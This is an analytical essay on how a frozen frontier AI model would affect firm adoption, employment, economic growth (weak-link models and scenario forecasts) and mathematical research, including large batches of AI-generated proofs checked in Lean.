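The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that by May 2026, 62 percent of Americans surveyed said they used generative AI at work or in their personal lives. A 2024 survey cited in Narayanan's presentation found that about 40 percent of US adults used it. If the two surveys are comparable and everyone eventually uses AI, the increase implies an *r* of about 0.5. Individual use is therefore spreading at least as fast as the fast curve.

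But the same 2024 data suggested that people used AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. That share has probably risen a great deal since, as agents can now work for hours on a task. The old figure still shows that many people can use AI without using it much.

Firms have adopted AI less widely than individuals have. Conversable Economist's *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (December 2025) called the adoption rate among US companies lower than readers might expect, given how much people talk about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 study, finds that use reaches 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

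Employees' own use of AI is also narrow. They use it in 23 percent of firms, and 65 percent of those firms limit it to three or fewer tasks, mostly writing, analysing documents and searching for information. Two-thirds of firms use AI to support people in their tasks, and only 2 percent report cutting jobs because of it. Some employees use AI although their firm hasn't officially adopted it, so a survey of managers can miss some use.

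Such surveys count a firm that uses AI to draft marketing emails as an adopter, just like one that has rebuilt a department around agents. The share of firms using AI is therefore a high estimate of *a*. If we count only work that firms have reorganised around AI, *a* is probably still near the bottom of the curve outside software.

### What has happened to jobs

If present models were already replacing workers in large numbers, employment would probably be falling in the occupations most exposed to AI. Three studies from the second half of 2026 looked for such a decline in different countries.

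In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records to compare young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI. In August, they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. In the November 2025 version, the gap was 16 percent and employment of older workers had not fallen, according to Tawil.

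Young people moving from exposed jobs to unexposed ones widen the gap between the two groups, so a gap of 19 percent doesn't mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs. If each group employs 100 young people and ten move from exposed jobs to unexposed ones, employment is then 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent, although nobody is out of work. Such moves probably explain only part of the Stanford result, since Tawil reports that employment in unexposed occupations had not changed in the earlier version.

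The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Firms that first respond to AI by leaving entry-level posts empty would produce this pattern. New permanent hires are a small part of the workforce, so even a sharp fall in hiring takes years to reduce total employment noticeably.

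Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a generally weak market for new workers may explain much of the decline. Economic slowdowns usually hurt young people first. Occupations exposed to AI may also differ from others in how sensitive they are to interest rates or how much they hired after the pandemic, so comparing occupations can't fully separate the effect of AI from these other causes.

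The three results are compatible with a real but limited effect on young people in exposed jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly found measurable productivity gains on narrow tasks, but early and mixed evidence for larger effects across the economy as a whole.

We can learn more from these studies about the models of 2024 and 2025 than about those of December 2026. Managers hiring in early 2026 relied on what they had seen by then, and few firms had reorganised their work. The data are evidence that AI had not yet displaced workers on a large scale, but they can't show what effect GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 would have after ten years of use. They may even overstate the effect of existing models, because some managers may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected better AI. If progress stalled, those managers might start hiring juniors again.

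### What a plateau would do to adoption

Firms have a reason to wait while models keep improving. Suppose a firm can spend $1 million to reorganise around today's model and save $400,000 a year. Over five years, it nets $1 million. Now suppose a better model will arrive in a year and double the annual saving, but will require a different reorganisation at the same cost. If the firm waits, it nets $2.2 million over the same five years. If it reorganises now and again next year, it nets $1.6 million.

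If no better model is coming, waiting a year reduces the firm's gain from $1 million to $600,000, so it should start at once. A stall that firms believed in could therefore speed up adoption, and it would make custom training more worthwhile for the same reason. Consultants could also sell the same proven reorganisation to many firms.

The strength of this effect depends on how much of the work a firm would have to repeat. If the first reorganisation also suits the better model, the firm gains $2.6 million by starting now and has no reason to wait. Cleaning up records and writing down procedures would help with almost any model, but software built to get around one model's mistakes might soon be useless. Firms that have delayed for other reasons, such as licensing rules or a lack of skilled staff, would gain little from a stall.

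There is almost no direct evidence on whether firms would keep adopting AI if progress stalled, because it hasn't stalled since they began adopting language models. The investment firm Sequoia Capital predicted that adoption would continue without delay, at a time when many people in the industry had begun to expect human-level AI later than before. It thought the main risk was the enormous spending on data centres. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups and has an interest in that forecast, but it is right to separate adoption from the timing of human-level AI, because a firm that saves money with a current model has no reason to stop using it when the next one is late.

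A fall in investment could still slow adoption indirectly. Conversable Economist points out that lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise capital. AI developers might then buy fewer chips, raise prices that investors had been subsidising, or send fewer engineers to help customers. But a surplus of existing chips would push prices down. Many internet companies failed after the dot-com boom, but people kept using the internet.

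A stall would also lower the final share, A. Each better model makes AI worth using in jobs where the previous one failed too often or needed too much checking. With a fixed model, only better tools and further training would add such jobs. Firms might therefore adopt AI faster but end up using it for less of their work.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technologies like the light bulb, which give only a one-time increase in output, from technologies like the dynamo, which keep improving and lead to further inventions. A fixed model might be like the light bulb, but it could still resemble the dynamo if firms kept finding new ways to organise work around it, as factory owners did with the electric motor.

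## Add the effects up to national output

The case for a very large effect on output is that copies could remove a limit on growth, the supply of workers. An economy can build more machines by saving part of its income, but the number of workers in rich countries usually grows by less than 1 percent a year. Each extra machine therefore has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the one before. If copies could fully replace workers, firms could add labour by buying chips. The extra output would pay for more chips to run more copies, so labour would grow as fast as the number of chips.

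Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 5 AI copies that can each do anything a worker can, and the number of copies doubles every year. In the first year, labour grows from 105 to 110, or 5 percent. In the fifth year, it grows from 180 to 260, or 44 percent. If 1 percent more labour raises output by 0.6 percent, a common assumption, output grows by 3 percent in the first year and 25 percent in the fifth, even if nobody builds any other machines.

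*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes simulations with GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI investment and growth, which includes this mechanism. In the simulations, world output could grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of all economically useful tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how far automation can go, and workers can't switch tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

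Potlogea and Ho don't take the exact figures literally. They call GATE's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the recommended AI investment in the same simulation is $25 trillion in 2025 alone. GATE also leaves out the robots that physical work would require and the time firms need to adopt AI.

These growth rates don't carry over to a fixed model, because in GATE the AI keeps learning to do more tasks. A fixed model can take on more tasks only through better tools and post-training. Its copies can multiply as fast as the chips that run them, but they are all limited to the same range of tasks.

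### Weak links

A weak link is a task that production can't do without and that limits output when other tasks become cheap. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of growth around such tasks. Let X be the output of the tasks AI can do and Z the output of all the others. Total output Y is then given by

Y^(−*r*) = *a*X^(−*r*) + *b*Z^(−*r*), with *r* = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

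where *a* and *b* are fixed weights and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below one, which makes *r* positive and every task essential.

In a competitive economy, the X term's share of the right-hand side equals *s*, the share of spending that goes to the tasks AI can do. If AI makes X unlimited, X^(−*r*) shrinks to zero, and the right-hand side falls to 1 − *s* of its old value. Solving for output gives

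new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

About two thirds of US output is paid to workers. If AI took over half of their work, *s* would be one third. At a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited amounts of this work would raise output by 19 percent (they report 18 percent). Output would rise by 50 percent at a σ of 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level at 0.75. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output again rises by 19 percent. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2.

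Most of the gain comes from the first copies. With *s* at one third and σ at 0.5, doubling the amount of this work raises output by 20 percent. Ten times as much raises it by 43 percent, and a hundred times as much raises it by 49 percent. Going from ten times to a hundred times therefore adds only about 4 percent to output.

The formula leaves out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. It holds Z constant, so in effect they sit idle. Suppose instead that these people, and any equipment they used, move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as everyone else. The remaining tasks then get 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as many inputs, Z rises by the same factor, and the gain becomes

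new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − σ))

With *s* at one third and σ at 0.3, output now rises by 78 percent instead of 19. The real gain probably lies between the two figures, because retraining an accountant as a nurse or an electrician takes time. Neither figure includes the additional factories, hospitals and equipment that a richer economy would later build for the remaining tasks.

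### From exposed work to a gain in output

For a fixed model, *s* should include only work that AI does successfully in firms that use it. Suppose that a third of output is exposed, that AI can do 40 percent of the exposed work successfully, and that half of that work is in firms that have adopted AI:

*s* = 0.333 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.067

The first number is a little high, because Arnon's estimate that 40 percent of labour income is exposed corresponds to about 27 percent of output. The other two are assumptions. The table shows the gain in output for this value of *s* and, for comparison, for a value of one third.

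| σ | *s* = 6.7%, freed workers idle | *s* = 6.7%, freed workers move | *s* = 33%, freed workers idle | *s* = 33%, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 10% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 15% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 32% | 238% | 406% |

At a σ of 0.5, a fixed model would raise output by 7 to 15 percent. Spread over ten years, that would add 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. Growth of 4 percent for a decade, the modest threshold for a transformation, would require a gain of about 21 percent. With *s* at 6.7 percent, a gain that large requires a σ above about 0.65 if the freed workers move, or above about 0.74 if they don't.

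If every firm eventually adopted AI, *s* would double to 13.3 percent, and the gain at a σ of 0.5 would be 15 to 33 percent. But if full adoption took 20 years instead of ten, annual growth would rise by the same 0.7 to 1.4 points for twice as long.

The calculation also treats AI's work as unlimited, which isn't possible if people have to check it. Suppose checking a task takes a sixth as long as doing it, and everyone who used to do these tasks now checks them. They can approve at most six times as much work as they used to produce. At a σ of 0.5, this raises output by 5.9 percent, not much less than the 7.1 percent from unlimited work. Checking reduces the gain mainly by keeping these people from taking other jobs, so the higher estimate of 15 percent no longer applies.

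### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti tested the importance of weak links by asking how much productivity would have grown if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. Total factor productivity in US private business grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. They divide this growth into a part that would have occurred anyway and a part that comes from machines improving faster than people:

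productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

They estimate a baseline of −0.1 percent a year, a capital share of 35 percent and a lead of 3.6 percentage points a year. Better machines therefore account for practically all the growth.

If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42 percent.

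The exact figure depends heavily on σ. It is 57 percent at a σ of 0.1 and 134 percent at 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen. The test also depends on a language model. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how many machines did in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of private-business tasks rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually happened half as fast, the minimum estimate of machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. Their March 2026 draft carries a warning that the numbers may change. A month earlier, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) had summarised their finding as automation causing around half of past growth.

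The comparison fits a fixed AI model only once every firm that can profit from the model uses it. Until then, the set of automated tasks keeps growing as firms give the model new ones. After that, better chips only make the same tasks cheaper, as in the 1950 test. Even then, the test is too pessimistic because it stops every kind of automation. Engineers could still automate farms, warehouses and building sites with other machines after frontier scaling stopped.

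### Forecasts for the next decade

Acemoglu's forecast is among the lowest. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He expected firms to profitably automate a little under 5 percent of the economy, so his total implies an average cost saving of about 14 percent on that work. If AI did unlimited amounts of that work, output would rise by about 5 percent at a σ of 0.5, even with the freed workers idle. Cheaper copies could therefore raise his estimate several times over if people didn't have to check most of the results. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and, according to Jones and Tonetti, estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure.

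An estimate by Anthropic comes close to version (a) of the stall, because it assumes that firms take ten years to fully adopt existing models. TIME reports the estimate as an extra 1.8 percentage points of US labour productivity growth a year. Anthropic later measured how often its models fail and cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Over a decade, the lower estimate would raise productivity by 10 to 13 percent, before accounting for tasks that AI can't speed up. The models in that study were weaker than those of December 2026, which should succeed more often and on more tasks.

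In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which presents three scenarios for the United States in 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In each scenario, Korinek, Jones and colleagues multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the share of that work people actually use it for and by the gain in productivity. They set σ at 0.5 and let displaced workers look for other jobs.

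| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the whole economy's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

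Only the modest scenario keeps the productivity gain per task constant after mid-2026, so it comes closest to describing a frozen model. But its estimate is probably too low for the models of December 2026. Its starting point, 14 percent of tasks affected, comes from data on how people used Claude in late 2025, when models were much weaker and firms had built less software around them.

A fixed model could plausibly reach the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent gain, though perhaps not by 2030. The scenario's 5.4 percent growth rate depends on how quickly the gain arrives, because adoption is accelerating as the period ends. If the same gain took ten years, growth would average 2.8 percent a year.

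According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, which a fixed model cannot do. Some economists who reviewed the scenarios considered the extreme one more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

### What double-digit growth would require

For the economy to grow 10 percent a year for 15 years instead of 2 percent, AI would have to make it 3.1 times as large as it would be with 2 percent growth (4.2 times its starting size instead of 1.35). Under the weak-link formula, if freed workers stay idle, AI would have to do unlimited amounts of the work in 93 percent of the economy for a σ of 0.3, 68 percent for 0.5 and 31 percent for 0.75. If the workers and their equipment move freely to other tasks, the shares are 55, 43 and 25 percent.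 All of these are far above the 6.7 percent in the calculation for a fixed model, and even the 13.3 percent in that calculation with full adoption.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They argue that standard theory allows double-digit growth only if five assumptions all hold.

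One condition is that AI quickly automates work throughout the economy. A fixed language model can't meet it because its range of tasks is too limited. Another condition is that people keep spending a large part of their income on what AI produces. More copies make this harder to satisfy when σ is below one, because the automated work becomes cheap and spending shifts to what remains scarce, such as personal care, land and energy.

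Moll and Imas say that someone must also buy the extra output and that firms must invest to produce it. A stall could encourage firms to reorganise around AI but discourage spending on data centres. Demand could fall short if most of the gains went to a few people. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, output is 32 percent higher than without AI, but workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher.

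The fourth assumption is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value. A halt to frontier scaling would give defenders time to learn what existing models can do, though attackers could also run more copies each year. The last assumption is that AI makes technology advance explosively by automating research and development. A fixed model would have to do this without developing a stronger model to replace it.

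On this account, double-digit growth requires all five conditions to hold at once, so a fixed model's limited range of tasks is enough to rule it out unless automated research finds a way around that limit. The baseline of 4 to 5 percent also assumes that AI keeps improving, so growth with a fixed model would probably be lower.

### How strongly do weak links bind?

Nobody has measured σ directly for the tasks that AI now does. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. They cite a review of many such studies that puts this elasticity at about 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ must be lower than this elasticity, because the studies also count the effect of firms moving whole tasks from people to machines.

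They find further support in the history of computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If tasks could easily replace each other, firms would have shifted enough work to computers to raise this share.

Korinek and colleagues set σ to 0.5, which traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. They note that some other estimates are above one. If σ were one or more, no kind of work would be a weak link, and unlimited amounts of one kind could raise output without limit. That seems implausible for the economy as a whole, since no amount of legal advice makes up for a lack of food, but it could be true of closely related tasks. For example, a firm short of salespeople might have AI build a better online shop.

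GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but this explains only part of the difference between their forecasts. At GATE's value, unlimited work on 30 percent of tasks raises output by 73 percent if the freed workers stay idle, and to about 2.5 times its old level if they move to the remaining tasks. An economy growing 20 percent a year would reach either level within three to five years. Growth could stay that high for longer only if AI took on more kinds of tasks.

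Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out what is special about AI. Among other changes, he suggests adding digital workers as a separate kind of labour that firms can accumulate through investment. This would remove the main drag on growth in their model, the slow improvement of human labour. But digital workers running on a fixed AI model could relieve that drag only in tasks they can do.

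Two of Coey's other points apply better to a fixed AI model. First, companies have strong incentives to direct their research at whatever holds production back, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's economic model new ideas improve machines in all tasks alike. If nurses became the scarcest workers, inventors would look for ways to save nurses' time. Second, people and AI may share a task that neither could do as well alone. A nurse who gets a good summary of each patient's history can look after more patients, even though AI can't replace her. Coey says he only suggests these extensions and hasn't built a model with them.

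The blog Bayesian Investor raises a different objection, that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer among the remaining weak links. Its author expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. In the fastest scenario in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches only 13 percent by then.

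If such robots arrived, the weak links would be inputs such as energy, which an economy can expand faster than its workforce. But the blog also says that robot software mainly needs more computing power and data, so this is largely an argument for continued scaling. A halt that covered only frontier language models might still let companies train the robots' software, but any resulting growth would come from new systems rather than more copies of existing ones.

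### A larger economy or a faster-growing one

A gain of 15 percent over ten years would leave the US economy more than $4 trillion a year larger. Growth would average 3.4 percent a year during that decade, then return to 2 percent.

Much fuller automation would still face this limit. If machines could do unlimited amounts of 95 percent of tasks and people had to do the rest, Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that output would rise 3.6-fold at a σ of 0.3. After that, output could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by about 0.5 percent a year, well below today's growth rate.

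Growth stays higher only if machines keep taking over new tasks. They do in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, because automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. Annual growth still reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if machines keep improving at the rate typical of private business since 1950. If all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Simulated income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Halting frontier scaling would weaken this feedback because new ideas could no longer go into larger training runs, though they could still improve tools, robots and other machines.

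Putting more resources into research doesn't necessarily make growth permanently faster either. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, so a one-time increase in research raises that stock but not its long-run growth rate. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than without AI, though the same increase in research would eventually make it about 10 percent larger. Several reviewers thought this underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

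A gain from AI might not show up as faster growth. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as electricity, cars and computers spread. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed these inventions just to maintain that pace. If so, part of a fixed model's contribution would make up for fading gains from older technologies, and growth could stay near 2 percent even while copies of the model did a large share of office work.

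## Test the case for mathematics and the sciences

A fixed model would matter far more if running many copies of it made research several times faster. Mathematics is a good place to test this because a company can give one model thousands of open problems at once, and a computer can check many of the answers.

OpenAI tried this in 2026. On 6 October, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

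### What one pass through 4,000 problems produced

The model made progress on 372 problems, or 9 percent of those it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. That would be about 234 full solutions, or 6 percent of the problems tried.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress.

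This is a tiny amount of computing. At 20 million tokens per problem, the run would take 80 billion tokens, while OpenAI's chips could produce about 19 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day in October 2025. Even if each of the new model's tokens took ten times as much computing power, those chips could have finished the run in about an hour. So the supply of copies did not limit the results. OpenAI could have tried every problem many more times, although when one attempt at a problem fails, the next will probably fail too.

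### How a computer checks a proof

In a formal proof, a computer checks every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. About 45 percent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language.

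Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation allows the solution 0³ + 0³ = 0³, which makes the statement false, and no proof of it would pass. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean could accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

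In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result.

Formal proof saves a great deal of human checking when the statement is short. One of the papers is 199 pages long, but its theorem can be stated in nine lines of Lean, using a standard definition from Lean's mathematics library. If a specialist needs 100 hours to referee an ordinary paper and two hours to check a formal statement, refereeing 722 papers would take about 36 working years, while checking 722 statements would take less than nine months.

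Some statements are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Compiling a proof can be difficult too. He needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

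Without a formal proof, one mistake can spread through several papers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a sign error, and the other two depended on that manuscript. None of the three had Lean code. Within days, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

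Other results in the release also build on each other. In one, the model proves that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two new theorems from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If a model produces results faster than people can confirm them, it may build on an error before anyone finds it.

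### More copies or a stronger model?

The October results came from running a new model on many problems, so they can't show how much of the success was due to the model's strength. Earlier results suggest that strength mattered a great deal.

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an earlier internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. The company's chief scientist first claimed six solutions and then lowered the count to at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The people who set the problems had already solved them, so the problems were probably easier than famous open ones.

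By August, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, had produced new results on ten long-open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000, at an existing model's prices. In a comment thread at the newsletter Understanding AI, the writer of an article guessed that Astra had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures OpenAI tried.

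At that rate, Astra would have solved 40 to 200 of the 4,000 problems in the October run. This comparison is very rough because it applies a guess about one set of problems to another. If it is even roughly right, a company could have obtained many new theorems by running Astra widely, but the stronger model found more.

OpenAI began training that stronger model on 28 August, and by 21 September it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model's proof that it can. The model had the proof by 5 September, eight days after its training began. Eight days would be very fast for pretraining a frontier model from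 scratch, so OpenAI may have given an existing model further training, which version (b) of the stall would allow.

OpenAI used many agents at once on this problem, and they took about 88 hours. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related work with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly using the older GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that they had a breakthrough on 15 August. Experts could therefore do important work with older models, but it took them far longer.

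The comparison is not a clean test of the two models. OpenAI started its attempt after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize problems, so it had reason to think a solution was within reach. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, and says he got no answer.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November also involved a human expert. The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's October release included a proof that none has a real part above 7/8, which took the model much longer than its usual three hours. Six weeks later, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

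Alpöge guided the approach until, in words that Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Few people have the knowledge to point a model in a promising direction as Alpöge did, so making many more copies of the model would not by itself let companies repeat this kind of collaboration on thousands of problems.

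If a stall began in December 2026, these models would count as existing ones. Mathematicians could keep using the model behind the October results even if nobody trained a successor, as long as developers made it available. A second pass through the same 4,000 problems might yield less, since the first would already have found most of the solutions the model could find easily.

### How much faster mathematics has become

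djbinder measured the change by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them and counting how many had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year saw four. An annual rate of 64 is 16 times that record, far above the threshold for transformative research, which is a decade's worth of results in two or three years.

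AI does not seem to have achieved this mainly by searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21 percent, in OpenAI's release.

The count favours famous problems, which attract the most effort from AI companies. An older list of more obscure problems, the hundreds posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, gives another baseline. A website that tracks them changed the status of 111 from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). That is five to six a month, though for some of them people had only rediscovered or verified old solutions.

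At the late 2026 pace of 32 problems every six months, the problems still open in the top 100 would all be solved within about a year. A fixed model would probably slow down sooner, because the remaining problems would be the ones it had failed to solve. Research could continue after that, since new theorems lead to new questions and one solved problem can provide the tool for another, but someone would have to decide which of the new questions are worth asking.

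Mathematical progress also involves more than solving famous problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing. It replaces a factor of log *n* in the running time with log *n* raised to the power 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, this would save less than a trillionth of the work, even if the new algorithm had no extra overhead.

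Aaronson still expects some of the ideas to have practical value once mathematicians understand them, though he allows that AI could understand and apply them instead. If people do this work, the new theorems will become useful no faster than mathematicians can read them, even when a computer has already checked every proof.

### Why other sciences would gain less

Mathematics suits mass deployment partly because some problems are very hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. Epoch AI has collected open problems for which a computer program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows in which every entry is 1 or −1. For any two rows, multiplying the entries in each column and adding up the products must give zero. Nobody had found such a grid when Epoch AI chose the problem, but a computer can check all 222,778 pairs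 of rows almost instantly.

Mathematicians also need no laboratory. A failed attempt at a proof wastes only computing time, whereas a failed chemistry experiment uses up materials and time on equipment that other researchers need. Biologists may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, and doctors who want to know whether a drug helps after two years have to follow patients for that long.

EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of how much these differences matter. (Ben Jones is not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model.) If AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. Broad adoption of AI's current abilities could double output in some fields.

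A simple formula shows what the larger estimates imply. If a share *e* of research work is physical and AI makes the rest *k* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*e* + (1 − *e*) ÷ *k*)

As *k* becomes very large, this approaches 1 ÷ *e*. A 15-fold limit would therefore correspond to a physical share of about 7 percent, and a three- to fourfold limit to a share of 25 to 33 percent. The table uses these shares, which are inferred from the reported gains, to show what less capable AI would do. Ben Jones and his co-authors may have used a different method.

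| Fields | Physical share of the work | Speedup if AI makes the rest 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and statistics | 7% | 1.9 | 6.3 | 15 |
| Chemistry and biology | 25–33% | 1.5–1.6 | 2.5–3.1 | 3–4 |

To reach these speeds, researchers would also have to move from desk work to experiments and find enough equipment to run them. If a laboratory's machines already run day and night, extra people cannot get more results out of them.

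For a fixed model, the most relevant estimate is the one for current abilities. Doubling the pace of research would be a large gain, but a decade's worth of results would still take five years. The 15-fold gain requires AI to do all the desk work, but in Epoch AI's October trial, models were still unreliable at designing experiments and interpreting the results. In a survey that EconoTimes cites, about 40 percent of researchers who actively use AI expected models to carry out entire projects without human direction by 2030, though they were presumably assuming that models would keep improving.

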